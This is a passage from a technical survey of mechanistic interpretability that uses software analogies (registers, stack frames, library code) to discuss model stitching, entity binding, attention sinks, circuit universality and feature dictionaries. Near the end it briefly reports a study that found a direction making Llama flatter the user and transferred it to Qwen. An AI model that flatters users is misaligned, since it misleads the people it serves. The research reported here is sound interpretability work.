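A one-nat rise in loss means the probability of the correct token falls, on average, to about 37% of what it was. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so after a rise of more than eight, the Pythia models can barely predict text. It isn't surprising that they also stop copying. The damage to GPT-2 small and large is more specific, though still serious.

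Deleting something that many parts use should cause broad damage. If rdi stopped working, nearly every program on Linux would fail, whatever it was computing. But a register in a calling convention also has a definite role, and it's less clear that these two directions do. Deleting the two main directions of the positional vectors instead removed only 2–32% of copying in four of the six models, so the original two aren't simply where the model stores position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that parts share these directions than that the directions have a fixed meaning.

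### Translating between embedding spaces

Functions compiled for 64-bit Windows take their first four integer arguments in rcx, rdx, r8 and r9, while Linux functions take them in rdi, rsi, rdx and rcx. A short adapter can copy each value to the right register for any function that takes four such arguments. If two conventions need only this much adaptation, they pass the same values in different places. Researchers can test whether this is true of two networks by finding out how simple an adapter between them can be.

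Some adapter is clearly necessary, as one would expect if training can settle on any rotation of the residual stream. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For most pairs of models, the two vectors for the same text were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04. Three models built on BERT, an older language model, were exceptions, with similarities of 0.38 to 0.68 to one another. Their shared starting point is a likely reason.

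The researchers then trained a translator, vec2vec, on one million vectors from each model, all from different texts, so it had no matched pairs to learn from. The training rewarded translations that another network could not distinguish from the target model's real vectors. It also required vectors to stay roughly the same when translated there and back, and pairs of texts to stay about as similar as before. On held-out questions and answers, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct ones. The closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one in 82–100% of cases.

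This can work only if the models arrange texts in similar ways relative to one another. The software equivalent is working out which Windows register corresponds to which Linux register by watching two unrelated sets of programs run. The method is less reliable on unfamiliar text. For one pair of models, it matched 84% of the questions and answers but only 1% of medical records. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

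Simpler adapters can do much of this work. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear maps. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the method to brain recordings and explains how to find a rotation without matched examples. The method groups each set of vectors into clusters, pairs clusters that have similar relations to the others in their set, fits a rotation to those pairs and refines it. *DuoJEPA* (2026) used matched examples from medical and satellite images. A single rotation with a change of scale found the right partner in 77–84% of cases, and an unrestricted linear map did at most marginally better. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) attributes such results to the distances between items being nearly the same in both spaces.

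Embedding models are a favourable case, however, because their developers train them to put texts with similar meanings close together. That training objective encourages similar distances. Language models are not trained to arrange the vectors passed between their layers in this way.

### Joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching tests these internal vectors. It runs the first layers of one network, converts the result with an adapter and runs the remaining layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique for image-recognition networks, and Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied it to language models of different sizes from the same family. Their adapter was an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained it only to reproduce the second model's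 internal vectors, not to improve predictions. These are the losses on web text:

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. That's fair for GPT-2 small into medium, whose loss almost exactly matched the smaller model's. The other five combinations had higher losses than either model alone. But all six could still predict text, so one affine map carries over most of what the second half of the network needs.

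In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tried a harder combination, joining a Pythia transformer to RWKV, a recurrent network. RWKV reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier positions. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and the same tokenizer. An affine map from one model's vectors could predict only about half of the variance in the other's. A larger nonlinear adapter, with 268.5 million parameters, predicted slightly more.

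The best combination ran five layers of Pythia and then 27 layers of RWKV. On easy science questions it scored 62.2%, compared with 65.3% for Pythia and 61.8% for RWKV. The score depended on the RWKV layers, since producing an answer directly after the five Pythia layers scored only 26.8%. On Wikipedia text the combination did much worse, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. Part of the increase came from training the adapter only on instructions and answers. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity to 21.7.

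The two networks also had no standard order of stages. Layers with the same number were hardly more alike than other pairs, and only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers were most similar to the Pythia layer with the same number.

A successful stitch doesn't prove that two networks represent the same information. Kotama and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers stitched networks for images to networks for birdsong, and even used random clustered vectors as input. A flexible adapter can learn to produce whatever the second network needs, especially if it is trained on the final task. Affine maps trained only to match internal vectors, such as those of Chen and colleagues, therefore provide better evidence of a shared format than large adapters do. The second model may still be unable to use what it receives. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*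 (2026) reports that passing internal vectors from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M through a linear translator failed on multi-step questions.

Versions of the same model are easier to join. *Represented but misread* (2026) stitched base models to versions that had been trained further and found that this did not generally disturb their judgments. This result and the three BERT-based embedding models suggest that fine-tuning leaves most of the internal format in place. An analyst who has worked out where a base model stores something therefore has a good idea where to look in its fine-tuned versions.

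An adapter that converts one model's internal vectors into another's can carry over some of an analyst's findings between separately trained models. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a text in Pythia-70M's internal vectors. These classifiers were about as accurate on converted vectors from Pythia-160M as classifiers trained on the larger model itself. Directions that made Gemma-2 2B answer in a particular language transferred unevenly to the 9B model. For some languages the converted direction worked about as well as one found in the larger model, and for others it had almost no effect.

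## Do networks keep temporary values in anything like a stack frame?

A stack frame has four properties that help a reverse engineer. It is private, because each call has its own frame. Its layout is fixed, so a variable at rbp−16 is there on every call. The function releases the frame when it returns, so the analyst knows when the values in it stop mattering. Frames also nest, so if f calls g, g's frame is created and released while f's stays in place. A transformer has storage with some of these properties, but no single structure has all four.

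### Where a transformer stores values

A transformer keeps one residual vector for each token position. All the vectors have the same number of dimensions, whereas a compiler makes each stack frame as large as its function needs. At every layer, each attention head computes a key and a value (the information the head can copy) from each position's vector. Software that runs the model usually caches the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

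In an ordinary language model, attention heads read only from their own position and earlier ones. A later token can therefore use what an earlier position stored but can't change it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the example "Tim loves tea", where the model can copy information about Tim to the position of "tea" but can't copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". This is stricter than a stack frame, since a function can overwrite its caller's local variables if it has their address.

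Values within a position have no such protection. Heads and neurons in every layer add to the same vector, and Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it.

### Values that share the same space

Two variables in a frame normally occupy different bytes, so changing one doesn't change the other. A compiler may give two variables the same bytes, but only if the program never needs both at once. Superposition lets a network store several values in the same dimensions at once, though with some interference between them.

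Suppose two features have directions $u$ and $v$, both of length 1, with $u \cdot v = 0.1$. If the network stores the values $a$ and $b$, the vector contains $au + bv$, and a layer that reads along $u$ gets

$$u \cdot (au + bv) = a + 0.1\,b .$$

Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small. When a layer reads one value, another value of the same size adds an error of about 4%. With $m$ such values the errors partly cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{m/d}$, or 36% for 100 values. Trained directions aren't random, so a real network can have smaller errors. A value that no layer needs any more causes as much interference as one still in use.

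Elhage and colleagues expected heavy demand for space in the residual stream. Halfway through a typical 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. The researchers also saw hints that some parts of the model clear space for others. For example, some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from.

### Erasing earlier writes

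When a function returns, it releases its frame by raising rsp. The old bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them. A transformer layer can only add to the residual stream, not overwrite it, so to remove a vector $w$, a later component has to add $-w$.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a head's output $w$ remained in the residual vector $x$ with the ratio

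$$\frac{x \cdot w}{\|w\|^2} ,$$

which is 1 if all of it is there and 0 if none is. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads had run. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head, and together they removed about 91% of its output. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what these six heads copied, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to that output.

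Erasure can mislead an analyst who uses direct logit attribution. This method multiplies a component's output by the model's last matrix to see which tokens it promotes, and ignores what later layers do. Suppose a head's output would add 2 to the score for "bottom", and later heads erase 90% of that output. The method assigns +2 to the first head and −1.8 to the later heads. The analyst sees one head promoting "bottom" and others suppressing it, but the net effect is only +0.2, and the first head may have been storing something unrelated.

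In the four-layer model, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect on average. The researchers also wrote a prompt about something in a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". Direct attribution credited the first head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit hardly changed when they gave that head unrelated text as input, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose the word.

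This evidence comes from one head in one small model, and the experiments don't identify which parts of the model use the head's output before it disappears. Still, the removal resembles the release of a stack frame, and it happens at a predictable layer.

### How models tie attributes to entities

A fixed layout would let an analyst find the same kind of value in the same place each time. Researchers have looked for one by giving models texts that describe several people or objects, where the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which person or object.

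Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts that place Alice in the French capital, for example, and Bob in the Thai one. They proposed that the model adds a matching label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. The vectors for the entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair $k$ are then

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(a) + b_A(k) ,$$

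and the model answers a question about Alice by finding the attribute with Alice's label.

Researchers tested this in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by estimating the difference between the first and second labels and using it to swap the labels on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the labels on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

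The labels also worked across tasks. With three pairs, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own labels and 33% for guessing. This is some evidence of a common format within one model, though Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that used another mechanism.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traced the process through the layers of Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the drink's position, it also stores the marks of the character and container, which serve as an address. A question about that character and container produces a matching pointer at the last token, and attention uses the match to retrieve the drink's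 mark. A second lookup uses this mark to fetch the drink itself.

| Position | Layers | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| Character and container | 20–34 | Their own marks |
| Drink | 33–38 | The marks of the character, container and drink |
| Last token | 34–52 | The mark of the drink to fetch |
| Last token | After 56 | The drink |

The evidence for the last two rows comes from copying the last token's vector from another story into the original. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, the right answer. In the other story, the right answer was tea, the first drink. Copying the vector from layers 34–52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong in both stories. The vector evidently encoded "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to tea. The last token's vector thus holds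 a pointer at one depth and the result at another, much as a register in optimised code holds different variables at different points.

This scheme becomes unreliable in longer texts. In lists of up to 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order determined the answer near the beginning and end, but in only about 20% of cases in the middle. The models also searched for the word in the question or used a direct pointer to the answer word. The method can also depend on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text bound colours to shapes by position, while models trained on images copied the attributes themselves.

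*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes something closer to offsets within a frame. In Qwen3-32B, a token in the description of one character carries information about that character in one set of directions and about the previous character in another, nearly unrelated set. Each set is a "slot" defined relative to the current character, as a stack offset is defined relative to the current frame.

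The model used the two slots for different questions. Suppose the text says that Alice is tall and then describes Bob. The model used the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens to answer who came after Alice. But changing that copy had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall, because the model used only Alice's own tokens to answer it. An analyst could therefore correctly decode "tall" from Bob's tokens and wrongly conclude that the model gets its answer there.

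### Changing a stored value

A program that swaps two variables overwrites both, but language models seem to leave the old values in place and work out the consequences when a question arrives. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. From the last token's vector in CodeLlama-13B, simple classifiers could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the queried box. Accuracy was below 30% when classifiers had to identify which box held each object, so the model had not kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes in that vector.

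Oh and Demberg (2026) similarly concluded in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* that when a text swapped the contents of two boxes, the models kept the original bindings and redirected the lookup when they answered. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of these questions correctly.

Removing an object doesn't free its storage either. Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the object's word as removed, and that the tag it actually uses is not tied to a box. This works if each object occurs only once, but it should fail in other cases. The researchers tested three of them and measured how often the model wrongly left out an object:

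| Instruction | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from one of two boxes that contain one | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought back the missing object in 59–74% of the failures in the first two rows, which supports the explanation. In a program, the failure would be like one function returning and deleting every variable called `hat` in the functions still running, which separate stack frames prevent.

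### Attention sinks and register tokens

Some positions hold values that have little to do with their own token or image patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such positions in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the model DINOv2, about 2% of the patches had unusually long vectors, mostly in uniform areas such as backgrounds. These vectors contained less information about their own patch than ordinary ones did, but more about the whole image. A classifier given only one of these vectors identified aircraft types with 79% accuracy, compared with 17% when given an ordinary patch's vector.

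The researchers concluded that the model was reusing redundant patches as scratch space. When they added extra tokens with no image content and retrained the model, the unusual patches disappeared. They called these tokens registers, after the storage in a processor. With DINOv2, a method for finding objects in images then improved from 35% to 55% on one benchmark, though it became slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

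Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons. Switching these neurons off reduced image-classification accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activity to a blank extra token left accuracy unchanged, even though the model had never trained with such a token. The model therefore needs these large activations, but they don't have to be in a particular token.

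Registers can hold usable information about an image. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a decoder to rebuild images from patches and registers. When they kept the patches but took the registers from a recoloured copy, the rebuilt image's average colour shifted towards the copy's. The registers are separate places to store information, but the design doesn't assign particular contents to each one, such as colour to register 1 and blur to register 2.

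Language models have a related phenomenon, the attention sink. Many heads give much of their attention to the first token, sometimes 20–50% according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), even when it only marks the start of the text. One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something. A rival explanation is that the sink temporarily holds information for the model to retrieve later. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes both.

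The rival explanation can't be right for the first token of an ordinary language model. That token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same whatever the rest of the text contains. It can hold a useful constant but not a temporary value. This argument doesn't carry over to vision transformers, where patches and registers can usually all attend to one another.

Sinks matter when software discards old cache entries to save memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts how Xiao and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens and found that predictions collapsed once the first few were discarded. Permanently keeping four initial tokens solved the problem. Such a cache frees storage by age, whether or not the model still uses the contents.

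### No markers and no nesting

In the worked example, `push rbx` and `pop rbx` show where f starts and stops using a register. A transformer has no such instructions, so Janiak and colleagues had to measure a head's output after every layer to find where it disappeared. Prakash and colleagues had to copy vectors layer by layer to find where a pointer became an answer. How long a value lasts may also change with the text.

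A transformer also can't open a new frame partway through a calculation. When a function calls itself, each call gets its own local variables, so the outer call's values are intact when the inner one returns. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which all add to the same vector at each position. A looped transformer runs its layers again, but the next pass continues with the vectors from the last one instead of getting new space for its own values.

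A model can get more space for temporary values by writing out its steps. To calculate (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), it can write that the first bracket is 5 and the second is 5, then multiply them. Each result has its own positions in the text, where the model can look it up when processing later tokens. Tang and colleagues suggest that this also helps a model track changes to the boxes, because the tags that tie a change to a particular box weaken over a long series of operations, and written steps divide the series into shorter stretches.

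Written steps can be nested to any depth that fits in the text, but the model has to keep track of the nesting itself. When it finishes an inner calculation, the intermediate results stay in the text and later tokens can still attend to them, including any that are wrong or out of date.

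## Do the same circuits recur from one network to another?

Two programs that sort lists may use different methods, separately written versions of quicksort, or the same compiled copy of `qsort`, the C library's sorting function. An analyst who has identified the sorting function in one program can expect to find the same instructions in the other only in the last case.

A claim that a circuit recurs in two networks can mean that they show the same behaviour, use the same algorithm to produce it, or contain the same weights. Shared behaviour reveals little about how the networks work, since any two good language models complete many sentences alike. If the algorithm is shared, an analyst who has found it in one network knows what to look for in the other, but not where. Only shared weights resemble library code, since the same library code appears in many programs.

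### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks, an idea researchers call universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) recounts that the first evidence came from image-recognition networks. The early layers of many such networks contained curve detectors and neurons that respond to boundaries between finely and coarsely detailed areas, and the circuits that produced these responses were also similar.

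In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) quotes Olah and colleagues on the hypothesis that the same circuits recur across networks. They thought that if its strongest form were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every network, but if it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

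Induction heads became the best-known example of a recurring circuit in language models. Trott notes that Olsson and colleagues (2022) found these heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths, and that the heads work with previous-token heads in each case. They are also a favourable example for recurrence. Copying a repeated sequence directly helps a model predict the next token, so there is an obvious reason for training to produce a head that does it.

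### Several algorithms for one task

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on tasks with a known mathematical structure. In one, a small network receives two reorderings of five objects (there are 120 possible) and has to compute the effect of doing one after the other. The researchers concluded that the network converts each input to a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and selects the reordering whose matrix fits the product.

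Six sets of matrices are useful for this task. The simplest represents each reordering as a single number, 1 if it consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. Another uses four-by-four matrices. Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned these two, but some learned others, and the number of sets each network learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

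Even the general principle is in dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and colleagues examined networks trained the same way on reorderings and found a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two solutions for addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face. Both place the numbers around a circle, so with twelve numbers, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°.

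- **Clock:** the network adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.
- **Pizza:** the network takes the midpoint of the two positions. For 5 and 9 this lies in the direction of 210°, and for 0 and 2 in the direction of 30°. These are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 2.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Groups of neurons arrange the numbers around circles in different orders, and each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain stretch of its circle. The network identifies the right answer by combining several circles. The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph. Two programmers can implement it with different data structures and so produce very different machine code.

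Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly one describes it. A more abstract description covers more networks, but an analyst can predict less from it about any one network's weights.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring parts in ordinary language models. They compared five copies of GPT2-medium that differed in their random seed. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated the activity of every neuron in one copy with that of every neuron in the others. The score for neuron $i$ was

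$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m} \right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with a random mixture of that copy's neurons. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that would appear even if single neurons had no special role.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, scored above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT2-small, at 4.16%. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but most neurons evidently have no close counterpart in another copy.

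The neurons that do recur usually have a clear meaning. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes years less likely as the next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) studied five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found that removing the recurring neurons significantly increased the loss, and that over 80% of them still recurred across the models at later stages of training.

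The networks may share more of what they learn than these percentages indicate. Because of superposition, two networks could represent the same features but spread them over their neurons differently, so few individual neurons would match.

### Attention heads in 26 designs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran a larger test on attention heads. They trained small language models with two, four or eight layers and eight or sixteen heads per layer, with and without MLP layers, using either of two optimisers. They also trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. In total they tested 26 designs, with 50 seeds for each smaller design and five for each 12-layer design.

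They compared heads by where they look. Let $A_h(p)$ be the table of attention proportions that head $h$ produces on prompt $p$. The stability of head $h$ over $N$ training runs is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{h'} \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p), A_{h'}(p)\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the other training runs, $h'$ over the heads in the same layer of run $n$, and $P$ is the set of prompts. The tables refer to token positions, so the arbitrary coordinates inside each network don't affect the comparison. Taking the best match also means that the order of heads within a layer doesn't matter.

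In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth.

A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because even heads with unrelated functions score above zero. This is because attention proportions are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their tables for a three-token prompt agree in two of three rows, so their cosine similarity is 0.67. On a prompt of $n$ tokens it is $2/n$, or 0.04 for 50 tokens. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability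 with longer prompts, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens.

The high scores in the early layers also need careful interpretation, because heads there resemble others in their own layer, so good matches are easy to find. Middle-layer heads are the most distinctive, so when one has no counterpart in another network, the two networks really differ.

How often a circuit recurs also depends partly on the choice of optimiser. AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, raised stability considerably in the eight- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers. Prediction quality hardly changed, so a user of the model would not notice the difference. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which is why Bali and colleagues suspect that unchecked weight growth contributes to instability.

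Removing heads one at a time suggested that the less stable heads become more important in later layers. The correlations were small and noisy, but if they hold up, some of the heads most worth understanding are among those least likely to recur. The method also ignores what a head copies. Bushnaq and colleagues showed, in an experiment on one attention pattern in several heads, that heads can attend to the same token and copy different information from it.

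### A steadier residual stream

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Let each row of $X$ be one network's vector for an input, and each row of $Y$ the other's, with the averages subtracted. In its simplest form, CKA is

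$$\frac{\langle XX^T, YY^T \rangle}{\|XX^T\| \, \|YY^T\|},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The entries of $XX^T$ are dot products between inputs, so the measure is high if the inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

Rotating the second network's vectors replaces $Y$ by $YR$, and $YR(YR)^T = YRR^TY^T = YY^T$, so the score stays the same. Two networks could therefore have a perfect score while storing every feature along different directions. The result is evidence that the networks share content, which fits the success of simple adapters between models, but it gives an analyst no reason to look for a feature along the same direction in both.

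### When previous-token heads form, and where

Trott followed previous-token heads through training. These heads should be easy to find because their job is simple and useful. Trott used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten stories and measured how much each head attended to the token just before the current one.

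The heads appeared at almost the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to all sizes and seeds together, explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The heads formed slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models.

The position of previous-token heads was less predictable. In the smallest Pythia, the strongest ones were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the layer varied even more between models of different sizes. So an analyst can expect a new Pythia model to have a previous-token head but still has to search for it, which is easy because the head's attention pattern is so regular.

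A head's attention pattern can also mislead researchers about what the head does. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model disambiguate words. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated". They found candidates in Pythia-14M, and removing them made the model worse at distinguishing meanings. But the heads were sensitive to the position and part of speech of the informative word. Several heads in Pythia-410M were less affected when these changed. Comparing the two models only on the original phrases would have made the heads look more alike than they are.

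The overall organisation of a network may recur more reliably than the position of any one head. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, trained from four different random seeds. For many tokens in context, they estimated how strongly each of the 16 heads supported or opposed the correct prediction, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar estimates sat close together. Word endings, numbers, repeated sequences and other types of token occupied similar regions of the map in all four seeds, although some details differed.

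### Do feature dictionaries agree?

Since features often don't line up with neurons, researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each internal vector $h$ of a model as

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i ,$$

where the directions $d_i$ form a large dictionary and only a few of the numbers $z_i$ are above zero for any one vector. Each direction is a candidate feature. If two language models had the same features, one might hope to see this by comparing their dictionaries.

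Two dictionaries for the same model may contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the reading directions and the writing directions. Only 30% of features were shared on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, and 42% on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,000. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight, and many of these had clear interpretations.

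In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and got a higher figure. On average, a feature had a counterpart in another dictionary about 75% of the time. Their dictionaries were smaller, and they compared only the writing directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the model's vectors and preserving its predictions. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

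As a group, even the unstable features covered much the same part of the space in every dictionary. Each dictionary divided that part up differently, just as the same points in a plane can be described using axes turned to different angles.

Agreement also depends on how long the dictionaries train and how strict the test is. At a threshold of 0.9, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found matches for about 20% of features after training on 200 million vectors, up from almost none for dictionaries fitted to a small sample.

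All these figures compare dictionaries for a single language model, so they measure the reliability of the tool. If two dictionaries for one model share 30% of their features, a similar overlap between dictionaries for two different models wouldn't show that the models differ. Comparing two binaries would raise the same problem if disassemblers listed different functions for the same binary.

A crosscoder learns one joint dictionary for two models, with a direction in each model for every shared feature, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They had separately found a direction in Llama that made it flatter the user. To translate this direction to Qwen, they picked the shared features closest to it in Llama and took a weighted average of those features'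 directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's internal vectors made Qwen flatter the user in a very similar way.

This shows that the two models represent something similar and that an analyst can find it in the second model with a learned translation. It doesn't measure what share of their features they have in common, because the researchers chose to reserve 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. An ordinary crosscoder has the opposite bias, because its training favours features that help reconstruct both models.

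### Models from different developers

Comparisons between models with different designs or training data are harder to interpret, because several things vary at once. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that different components carried out similar algorithms across model sizes and stages of training. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found circuits for the same programming concepts in two models that write code, but different layers handled the concepts in each model, and the circuits built up differently.

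Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found larger differences. Xu tested Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models that each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parts for each token. One test was the name task, in which the model has to say who received a gift. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns and fixed their outputs at average values. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

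| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. In Pythia, removing the name-mover heads alone slightly improved accuracy. But removing them together with the inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the inhibition heads alone, and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. The two types evidently form a second route to the answer, in later layers than the previous-token heads. An analyst who recognised the name movers from GPT-2 and stopped there would have missed the heads that Pythia depended on most. Xu also tested three other tasks, including continuing a sequence such as the days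 of the week. Among the twelve combinations of task and model, no two had both the same main type of head and a similar effect size.

The models may still have more in common than the table suggests. Removing OLMoE's inhibition heads left its accuracy unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one, measured in scores before softmax, from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contributed in all three models, but the models differed in how much their final answers depended on them. Xu tested only one training run of each model, so some of the variation could come from the random seed.

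GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts, which is odd because researchers first worked out the name circuit in that model. Differences in the prompts may be part of the reason.

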